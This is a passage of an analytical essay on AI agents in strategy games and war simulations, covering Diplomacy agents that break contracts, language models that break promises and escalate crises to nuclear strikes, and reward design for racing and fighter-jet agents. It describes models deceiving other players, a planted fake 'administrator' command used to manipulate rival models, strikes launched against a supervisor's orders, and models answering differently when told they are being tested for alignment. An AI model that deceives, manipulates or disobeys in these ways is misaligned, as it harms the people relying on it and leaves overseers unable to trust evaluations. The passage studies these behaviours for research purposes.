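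Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied broken promises in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents' messages were simple enough to leave no doubt about what they had agreed. Agents could propose contracts for the next turn, and they judged each contract by simulating how the game might go with and without it. At first the contracts were binding, and agents that could make them clearly beat agents that couldn't.

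The researchers then added agents that could break their contracts. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the study, describes two kinds. Simple Deviators agreed to a contract and then moved as if they hadn't. Conditional Deviators chose the moves that would do best if the partner kept to the contract. Both beat the honest agents, the Conditional Deviators overwhelmingly.

For example, two neighbours might agree to leave the province between them empty and send their armies elsewhere. An agent that forgets the agreement may enter the province by luck, but one that counts on its neighbour's honesty knows that the province will be empty and that the neighbour's army will be too far away to defend its home.

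The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, changed their goal after a betrayal and tried to make the betrayer do worse. Both defences reduced the gain from breaking contracts, but sanctioning worked better than refusing to negotiate.

Finally, the researchers trained deviators against the Sanctioning Agents over many games. The deviators learned to keep more than 99.7% of their contracts. They broke one only when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little to retaliate, usually late in the game. They still came out slightly ahead of the Sanctioning Agents. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that made 100 contracts a game would break about one every three games.

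The trained deviators kept their contracts only because breaking them no longer gave them an advantage, and they stopped keeping them where there was no threat of punishment. The defence also relied on agents that didn't play purely for their own gain, since punishing a deviator uses units that could be taking centres. DeepMind notes that an agent might therefore have an incentive to stop punishing, which would gradually erode cooperation. It suggests that carrying reputations from one game to the next might help.

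### Language models at the same table

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without being trained on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a text description of the board and a list of its legal moves. The tested model played France, and a small model, Devstral-Small, usually played the other six powers. The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them.

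| Model | Non-aggression promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. Cicero's 0.76% is a share of all its messages, most of which contained no promise, so it can't be compared with these figures.

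Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice and broke those that most limited their freedom. Incompetence could explain part of this pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a correct order. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and support orders were especially error-prone, so some of the broken support promises may have been failed attempts to help. The non-aggression figures are better evidence of betrayal, because a badly written order rarely causes an invasion. Even so, in a check, different runs of the automatic judge agreed on only 84% of the messages.

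Changing the prompt, without changing the models' weights, had a large effect on how they fought. With a plain prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. That fell to 24.1% with an aggressive prompt that told it, among other things, that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 games out of 10 with the aggressive prompt and 3 out of 10 without it.

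In another experiment, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over using a method the researchers chose. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while messages containing a hidden command to obey, supposedly from an administrator, succeeded 31% of the time. Only one small model played the recipients, so other models may be harder to fool.

Friendship may also have held some models back. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. When the models could talk to each other, it scored about the same as Kimi K2, and when they couldn't, it did clearly better. Duffy and colleagues had guessed that a model with many friends becomes reluctant to take their territory. This result fits their guess, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

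In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 language models fought 54 two-player matches in which they could exchange messages and offer peace. They accepted peace only once. This may be partly because there was no third player to unite against, and partly because peace counted as a draw and the prompt told the models to pursue victory.

### When the game expects betrayal

Diplomacy players know that the others may lie to them, and many play for that reason. Breaking an alliance is as acceptable in the game as bluffing is in poker. If the designers want the highest score and a betrayal raises it, the agent has done what they wanted. By this standard, Diplodocus's attack on Austria was good play. A betrayal can still be a mistake when the partner would have been worth more than the centres gained.

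This defence doesn't work as well for Cicero, because its developers wanted largely honest dialogue as well as a high score. Cicero fell silent before an attack and then made up an excuse. The excuse failed the developers' own standard, even though the rules of Diplomacy allow it. The silence is more debatable, because a player has no duty to warn of an attack and a filter that blocks harmful messages will naturally block a message announcing one.

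The players' consent also had limits. They had agreed to hear lies about territories such as Belgium and the Black Sea, but in the original league they had not been told that one of the players was a program. It is therefore hard to argue that they had accepted its claim to have a girlfriend as part of the game.

DeepMind's deviators are the easiest case. The researchers built them to break contracts, and they broke contracts.

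All these results are a poor guide to negotiation elsewhere because the players were anonymous. Zijlstra could refuse to trust Italy for the rest of that game, but in the next one he wouldn't know which player was Diplodocus. An agent trained this way has no reason to protect its reputation once a game is nearly over, whereas governments and companies usually have to deal with each other again.

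## Language models in simulated international crises

The language models that played Diplomacy had not trained on the game. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulations the models had not trained on, and some of them started arms races or fired nuclear weapons. The models received no reward for anything they did in these simulations, so a reward that counts only defeating the opponent can't be the direct cause of their behavior, even though they can look like agents trained only to win.

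In a typical experiment, a program gives the model a written description of the crisis and prompts it to choose its country's next action. The model responds in text, the program works out the consequences, and the next turn starts with a new description. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, so winning a game by launching a missile doesn't make the model more likely to launch one in later games. The prompt sets the model's objective, but its tendencies come from earlier training, first on huge amounts of text and then usually on people's ratings of its answers.

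Researchers can look up a trained agent's reward, but they have to work out why a language model *escalates*, or moves to a more violent or less reversible action. The cause may be the aim in the prompt, the scenario, the list of available actions or the text the model learned from.

### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments in 2024. A single language model controlled eight countries at once, and the researchers scored how far its actions escalated the conflict. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that all five escalated in some form, and that arms races developed even from a neutral start.

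Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalations. Nuclear strikes and other extreme violence were rare, but they occurred with most of the models and were hard to predict. Even a very low rate matters when many countries act over many turns. If each of eight countries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching a nuclear strike on each turn, the chance of at least one strike in a 20-turn game would be about 15%.

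An experiment without human players can't show whether people would have escalated as much as the models in the same game. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

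These models are now several generations old. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve later ones, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's twenty-one crises

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a cautious president who worries about looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads but a far larger army, and an unpredictable leader who likes dramatic gestures.

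On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and an action, which don't have to match. Both sides act at the same time. The model picks its action from a list of 30, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Each action has a value, from −95 for complete surrender through 450 for a limited nuclear strike to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models see descriptions of the actions but not their values.

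Payne also added accidents. Any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling has a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action learns that the escalation was unintended.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The other nine could run to 40. These are the results without the games between copies:

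| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back while its opponents took territory. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances (counting both sides of the game it played against itself). In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances. Claude escalated steadily in both settings and often threatened enemy cities, but never attacked them.

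The reversal is clearest between Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If deadlines made no difference, three wins and three losses would split this way only one time in 20. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the deadline games also used different scenarios, some with higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He also reports that GPT-5.2 backed down in early runs of one scenario, First Strike, when nothing enforced the deadline, even though the prompt said that survival required striking first. These runs support the deadline explanation, but he doesn't say how many there were.

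### Did the models set traps?

Payne describes the models as skilled deceivers. Claude matched its signal 84% of the time when it chose a low-level action, but went further than it had signalled 70% of the time when it chose a mid-level one. Payne interprets this as Claude building up trust and then exploiting it.

According to the paper's appendix, however, neither side sees the other's signal until the turn is over. A false signal can therefore only affect what the opponent expects later, not mislead it about the action that accompanies the signal. This makes it a much weaker means of deception than a false promise in Diplomacy.

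One of Payne's main examples is a game in which GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, one turn before the deadline, launched a massive attack on Gemini. He writes that GPT-5.2 had turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon. But on that turn GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose the same action, which an accident then escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini was surprised, having predicted a conventional attack, but the record contains no evidence that GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise.

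### Ninety-five per cent of what?

Press reports disagree about how often Payne's models used nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that the models used tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 75% of games and threatened strategic strikes, which would destroy cities, in about half. The paper gives 95% and 76%.

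The paper counts the games in which at least one side went that far. It also reports how often each model did so, and readers can use those percentages to work out how many of the 42 sides (two per game) went that far.

| Level reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Sides that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 20 of 21 (95%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 16 of 21 (76%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |

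Live Science's numbers are close to those in the last column, so it may have counted sides as games. It may also have misread Payne's post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), which says that "fully three quarters" of the games reached strategic threats. The correct figure for games with tactical nuclear use is 95%. The only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

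Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a First Strike game, although Live Science reports that no model did. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident. It had chosen the action just below that level in one case and an action three steps below in the other, the largest jump an accident could cause.

The post also says that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike, but in the paper that figure covers every action from nuclear signalling upwards. For tactical strikes and anything above them, the paper gives 18% in one place and 4 of 28 cases (14%) in another.

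Payne wrote the seven scenarios to put the models under different kinds of pressure, and other scenarios could have produced very different percentages. These percentages therefore don't estimate the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis, or even in a typical simulated one.

### What counted as winning

Payne writes that he assumed the players would seek their state's security, but that the code doesn't make this aim explicit. The rules and scenarios still gave the models something to win.

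A side wins outright if the territorial balance reaches 5 points in its favour. If time runs out first, the side with more territory wins. After each turn, territory moves towards the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two hidden values. Deaths don't count towards the score. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but a side can win even if its own forces are badly depleted.

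The rules also rewarded a side for using a nuclear weapon early. Until either side has used one, a threat to destroy cities counts as 350 instead of 850, a rule Payne included so that empty threats would carry less weight. Suppose Alpha makes such a threat while Beta merely signals, at 125. The gap is 225 before any nuclear use and 725 afterwards, so the same threat gains more than three times as much territory once a nuclear weapon has been used. The models couldn't see these numbers, but they could see after each turn how much territory had changed hands.

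No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, in 21 games. Payne calls this result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the same scoring may explain it. A concession has a lower value than anything the opponent is likely to do, so it usually loses territory. The game offered no settlement that both sides could count as a success. The closest option, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices.

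The scenarios also discourage compromise. In one, two countries compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns gets everything. The prompt for another, First Strike, includes the words "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A third includes a warning that backing down would make allies defect. Some prompts describe a possible catastrophe, but none describes any gain from compromise.

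GPT-5.2 was losing the contest for minerals when it reached the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won. Under the rules this was sound reasoning. Restraint had no chance of winning, and the enemy couldn't retaliate after the final turn. When only the result counts, any chance of winning is better than certain defeat. If a strike wins with probability $p$ but also costs $c$, on the scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, striking is better only if

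$$2p > c$$

With an even chance of success, any penalty above 1 would make restraint the better choice. Payne's game left the models to supply such a penalty themselves.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect of time in a simpler game, in which language models repeatedly decided whether to attack each other. Every observed game with a fixed end led to conflict, as standard theory predicts. In the last round, neither side has a future relationship to protect, so both attack. Knowing that, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Letting the models talk made it less common for both to strike first, and most of the remaining wars began with an attack by one side.

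### What the models brought with them

The scoring can't fully explain the models' behaviour in Payne's games, because the three models played differently under the same rules. Under those rules, an all-out attack on the final turn would have gained GPT-5.2 the most territory, but the model chose smaller strikes and, in at least one game, explicitly limited them to military targets.

Payne suspects that this restraint comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People tend to prefer peaceful answers, so the model may have learned to avoid escalation unless the pressure is strong enough. He can't test this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe his hypothesis as explaining how such training makes models escalate, which is nearly the opposite of his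 argument.

Payne also considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave in certain ways. He replies that each model played both Alpha and Beta and kept its own style in both roles. That is a good reason to think the roles don't explain the differences between the models. But the prompts could still have had a large effect, because all the models received them, and a prompt that made every model more aggressive would leave the differences intact. Gemini's "madman" style, for example, may partly reflect the prompts, since the model called its unpredictability a tool while playing leaders such as Beta's, whom the prompt described as unpredictable.

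### Giving Red an aim

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) changed the aim and got a different result. They gave language models control of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, that had an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could propose any move instead of choosing from a fixed list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without any demonstrations.

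In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suggest that escalation in these games comes from the games' objectives rather than the models' dispositions.

They are cautious about drawing broad conclusions from these results. They ran each version only a few times, and a model that uses nuclear weapons in half its games would still avoid them in three games out of three about 12% of the time. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had no set goals and no list of actions, and they say they don't know which of these differences mattered.

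Their third version narrows the possibilities a little. If players could still propose any move, a model will use nuclear strikes without being given them on a list. A list might still make strikes more common, because a player choosing from 30 options, several of them nuclear, may treat the nuclear ones as normal moves.

An aggressive prompt had a similar effect on language models playing Diplomacy. The reasoning models that tampered with a chess game had also been instructed to win.

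### The books about nuclear war

Panda and Reddie put more weight on the text that models are trained on. Classic works of nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer describe how to end a nuclear war after the first strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their enemies believing them. They discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training text.

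This is plausible and would help explain why the models wrote so fluently about credibility and the dangers of looking weak, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different writing about war. It also can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 had the same training data in games with and without a deadline. The prompt determines whether a model is playing a national leader, and the training text may determine what it predicts such a leader would do to win.

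AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also points out that there are no data on how to fight a nuclear war, because there has never been one in which both sides had nuclear weapons. A model has therefore been trained on thousands of pages of theory about such wars but no accounts of real ones. Human strategists, who would have to live with the result, lack the same evidence.

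### One added sentence

Models may also behave differently because they can tell that they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has models advise Alpha, a country competing with its neighbour for a resource called "oranium". Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the neighbour and ends the game. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

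The opposite kind of hint makes models more peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, most of them newer than Payne's, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Five facts about the war were each set to low or high, giving $2^5 = 32$ versions, and each model judged every version ten times. Each model then repeated the task with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

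The average answer fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The added sentence also changed how much each fact mattered. The table shows how many standard deviations the answer moved when a fact changed from low to high. The standard deviation is based on how widely a model's answers varied.

| Fact | Effect without the added sentence | Effect with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
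| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

An agent whose only objective was to defeat the enemy would have a large number in the first row and zeros in the others. The language models gave the most weight to the chance of success, but civilian deaths came fairly close. Earlier training evidently leads the models to give some weight to the victims of war, even without an instruction in the prompt.

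The added sentence made the models look more humane, but mainly because they gave less weight to success and public support. The extra weight they gave to civilian victims was small enough to be due to chance, and they gave less weight to military deaths than before. Chupilkin claims only that the models answer differently when told what the test is about, not that they were faking. That is already a problem for anyone who tests a model before using it in a military system, because the test may not predict what the model will do later.

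These results also weaken the case that an explicit aim is enough to make models warlike. The prompt named a goal for the war, and the average answer was still only about 21 out of 100. But the models made a single judgement, with no opponent, score or deadline, and half of the versions of the prompt gave the war a low chance of success. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do on turn 14 of a crisis it is losing.

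### Whether such games are worth playing

Panda and Reddie argue that treating games between language models as ordinary war games is a category error. Analysts run war games to learn how people make decisions under pressure, and they learn as much from the players' discussions as from the moves. A game between models produces data about models instead. Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, help referees judge unusual moves, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns after a game between people.

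Payne hopes language models could become a useful way to explore crises, though he doesn't propose that they should make nuclear decisions. They can play thousands of games that would take people decades. Their usefulness depends on knowing where they reason like people and where they don't, and his experiment had no human players for comparison.

A stronger reason to run these games is that armed forces are already adopting AI for planning and analysis. If an officer in a crisis asks a model for options, the model's behavior under a deadline matters, whether or not it resembles a human's. League and Dawson make this case and want AI systems to play the roles in war games that they are likely to have in real decisions. AI Frontiers objects that AI doesn't have the role these studies give it. American law calls for a human to remain part of any nuclear decision, and the presidents of the United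 States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. But those rules cover the launch itself, and a model can influence a decision long before then through the options it recommends.

Human players are also a biased standard for comparison. League and Dawson note that war games push people towards action more than real life does, because players who give up a day for a game expect something to happen. Some of the escalation by language models may therefore come from the format, and would then appear with any players.

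Most of the competing explanations are cheap to test. Researchers could run one crisis in four versions, with or without an explicit aim and with a list of actions or free choice. Playing each version 50 times would give them 100 games with an aim to compare with 100 without, and 100 games with a list to compare with 100 without. If an aim raised the rate of nuclear use from 40% to 60%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about four times out of five. Payne's models produced about 2,400 words per turn, so 200 games would generate a great deal of text, but they would need no human players. Testing the effect of the training text would cost much more, because someone would have to train several models from scratch on different collections of text.

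## Objectives that count more than victory

Payne's games did not penalize nuclear war, so any penalty had to come from the models themselves. Designers can instead subtract points for what they dislike, forbid it outright, make the agent play more like humans, or change what earns points.

### The price of a collision

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is an agent that Sony trained to race in the driving game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Its designers documented in unusual detail how they penalized bad conduct, though the game is not a war game. Drivers have to overtake at high speed without hitting each other unfairly, but the rules on what is unfair are vague, and human judges called stewards decide each case in context.

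Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, built the reward from eight parts, not all of which applied on every track. The main part rewarded progress along the track. With that part alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow at a safe distance and collect points without risking a crash, rather than race. The designers therefore added points for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal deduction for losing it. Without the deduction, an agent could have gained points by repeatedly letting a rival past and overtaking it, much as the SMAC agents farmed shields.

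Collisions were harder to penalize, because the game records that two cars touched but not who was to blame. The designers first tried to work out blame from the situation. As they tried to model blame more accurately, they produced agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive, probably because an agent has no reason to avoid a collision if the reward formula blames the other driver.

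For the final races, the designers penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty for hitting a car from behind. This second penalty grew with the square of the difference in speed, so it was a hundred times as large at a difference of 10 metres per second as at 1 metre per second.

Agents had particular trouble avoiding collisions on the Sarthe track, where cars exceed 300 kilometres per hour. Raising the general collision penalty made them very timid. For example, if an overtaking attempt earns 1 point and carries a 20% risk of contact, a penalty of 2 makes the attempt worth $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the agent tries it, but a penalty of 10 makes it worth −1, so the agent stays behind. The designers instead added a penalty for the collisions that stewards would probably punish, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

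Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalties and retrained the agent. It became notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers found its driving much too unsporting. Agents that practised only against the game's own slower drivers also became too aggressive, while agents that practised against an aggressive opponent lost their competitive edge. Self-play alone was also inadequate, because a person may brake slightly earlier than GT Sophy before a corner, and an agent that has trained only against copies of itself will run into the back of that person's car.

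It is hard to tell how much these penalties slowed GT Sophy. In July 2021, four copies of it lost a team event against four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. They won the rematch in October by 104 to 52, but by then the designers had changed the network, the training and the opponents as well as the reward. GT Sophy was evidently still fast enough to beat champions despite the penalties in its reward, but it still drove badly at times. In the October race at Sarthe, it was penalized twice for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

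For the crowded start at Sarthe, the designers used a policy that test drivers found acceptable, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. In a friendly rematch they kept the starting policy for the whole race, and the results were similar. This is limited evidence that using the acceptable policy throughout does little to hurt performance.

Even a well-chosen penalty can't make an agent avoid a car whose position it misjudges. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later agent that relies on images. The agent raced at champion level, but at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did. GT Sophy, which receives the exact positions of nearby cars, avoided collisions better in the first corner.

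### Rules that an aircraft must not break

An agent penalized for breaking a rule can still break it if the gain is large enough. A *hard limit* prevents this. Designers can delete the forbidden actions, let a separate program override them, or discard any policy that breaks the rule in a test. The filter that kept Pommerman agents from certain death was a hard limit, and it made them stronger because they survived long enough to learn.

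The winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials relied on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid. When the programme moved to real aircraft, its agents had to obey such rules. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in the first in-air dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA dates the flights to 2023, with more in 2024.

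DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the programme's list of requirements. The agents had to stay within the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can safely handle. They also had to avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow the rules for combat training and weapons use.

To check compliance, the team put safety pilots in the X-62A who could switch off the AI. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The team also started with defensive manoeuvres before allowing attacks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that in the later nose-to-nose engagements the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart.

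The Debrief reports that Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said publicly that the agents had never violated the training rules. This is encouraging, but it comes from an organisation that ran the tests, and the sample was small, at 21 test flights by the laboratory's count. An agent that broke a rule on 13% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 without a violation. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, so the flights did not all test the same agent.

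Valpiani said the X-62A's safety features let the team take more technical risk. A record free of violations could therefore mean that the agents had learned the rules or that the systems around them enforced the rules well. Counting how often the automatic protections activated would help distinguish between these explanations.

The loss in fighting strength from these limits is unknown. When DefenseScoop published its report, the Defense Department had not told it whether the AI had beaten the human pilot. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, according to Breaking Defense (2024). That is a fair answer for a safety test, but the size of the loss would be useful to know, and researchers could estimate it by running the same agents in a simulator with and without the limits.

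A hard limit can fail because designers left out a rule that matters, or because the agent operates right at the limit. If a rule forbids passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and closer passes win more fights, an agent trained only to win will aim for exactly 500 feet. If its sensors are as likely to read high as low, it will then break the rule about half the time. Designers therefore have to set the limit well beyond the distance that is actually dangerous. They also have to decide which rule takes priority when avoiding the ground and avoiding another aircraft require opposite manoeuvres.

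### Staying close to human play

Many rules of good conduct are difficult to write down, but people follow them when they play, so records of human games contain some of them indirectly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that uses such records. They first trained a network to predict human moves. This network supplies the *anchor policy* $\tau_i$ for player $i$. The agent then looks for a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

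$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ is how the others play, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The penalty is zero if the agent plays exactly like the anchor, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much score the agent will give up to stay human-like. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best policy chooses each move $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$.

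In a hypothetical Diplomacy position, people support their ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking raises the expected score by five percentage points.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Chance that the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in Diplomacy without conversation. An agent that only imitated people predicted their moves well but played weakly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about equally well and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than similar agents that ignored human play, and it predicted people better. So a strong pull towards human play makes the agent play worse, but a weak one may help. The gain from a weak pull is uncertain because, in games among a varied pool of programs, piKL averaged 32.9% and its closest rival,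 which had no such pull, averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

Meta then built the same idea into the self-play training of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with an agent that started from human play but then trained without the penalty. Against a mixed group of programs, that agent scored 15% on average, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play as training went on, and they did far worse against human-like opponents when every agent used the same search. The penalty therefore had to stay in place throughout training, even when an agent started from human games.

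The evidence on cooperation is more limited. The three experts who reviewed the tournament games each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Yet Diplodocus also lured Zijlstra into leaving Austria exposed.

The choice of multiplier, $\lambda$, helps explain this. Diplodocus used values of $\lambda$ up to 0.1 when predicting the other players' moves, but 0.0001 when choosing its own moves after the first turn. At 0.0001, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies the odds of a move by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The human term therefore affected Diplodocus's predictions about other players much more than it restrained its own moves.

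A larger multiplier would have kept the agent closer to human play, but people betray their allies in Diplomacy too. It would also have made the agent less likely to use good moves that people rarely play. For example, if people choose a move once in 10,000 games and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the move needs an advantage of about nine percentage points before the agent plays it half the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, it needs an advantage of 92 points.

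### Points for disarming

Human-like players still want to conquer Europe if that is what the game rewards. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the reward. Their version of Diplomacy lasts a fixed number of years, $T$, and has no winner. Each winter, a player receives points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, so its final score is

$$W_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C_{i,t} - U_{i,t} \right)$$

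where $C_{i,t}$ is the number of centres and $U_{i,t}$ the number of units that player $i$ has in year $t$. A country with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, and one with five centres and one unit earns 4 points. If the players occupied all 34 centres and disbanded every unit, they would earn 34 points a year between them. All seven can therefore gain together, which the usual scoring makes impossible. But conquest can still pay, since each captured centre is worth a point a year and an undefended centre is easy to take.

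Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, and then everyone disarms. If anyone attacks, the others rebuild their armies and take the attacker's centres, so the attacker doesn't benefit. Everyone earns more by disarming earlier. The exception is when the players disarm two years before the end, because an attacker may then have time to profit before the others can retaliate.

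The researchers then had language models play the full game, with the rules in a prompt and no training on them. Copies of the same model played all seven countries in five ten-year games. The researchers scored each model by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is zero if any player earns nothing. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2 also did better than players that moved at random, but many of the other models did not. Players took far fewer centres from each other than they did under the standard rules.

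To test whether this peace would survive an aggressor, the researchers built an exploiter. It behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. Then it switched to a policy trained on ordinary Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, and conquered its neighbours. Once it held more than ten centres or only two years were left, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

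A single exploiter could benefit. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less. The models disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a defence. Mukobi and colleagues call the models' messages "extremely dovish and credulous". They ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The scoring rule is only partly to blame. It doesn't reward players for leaving themselves defenceless, because losing a centre lowers their score every year, and the stable peace in the proof depends on retaliation. The models weren't skilled enough to retaliate. Training an agent on this payoff against exploiters, opponents trained to find its weaknesses, as AlphaStar's league did in *StarCraft II*, might teach it to keep some forces back for defence.

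However, changing an agent's payoff doesn't change its enemy's. The exploiter disarmed at the end because it was scored by the same rule as its victims. An enemy scored only on territory would have kept its army. Since Welfare Diplomacy has no winner, its scores can't show how much military strength an agent gives up by playing for welfare.

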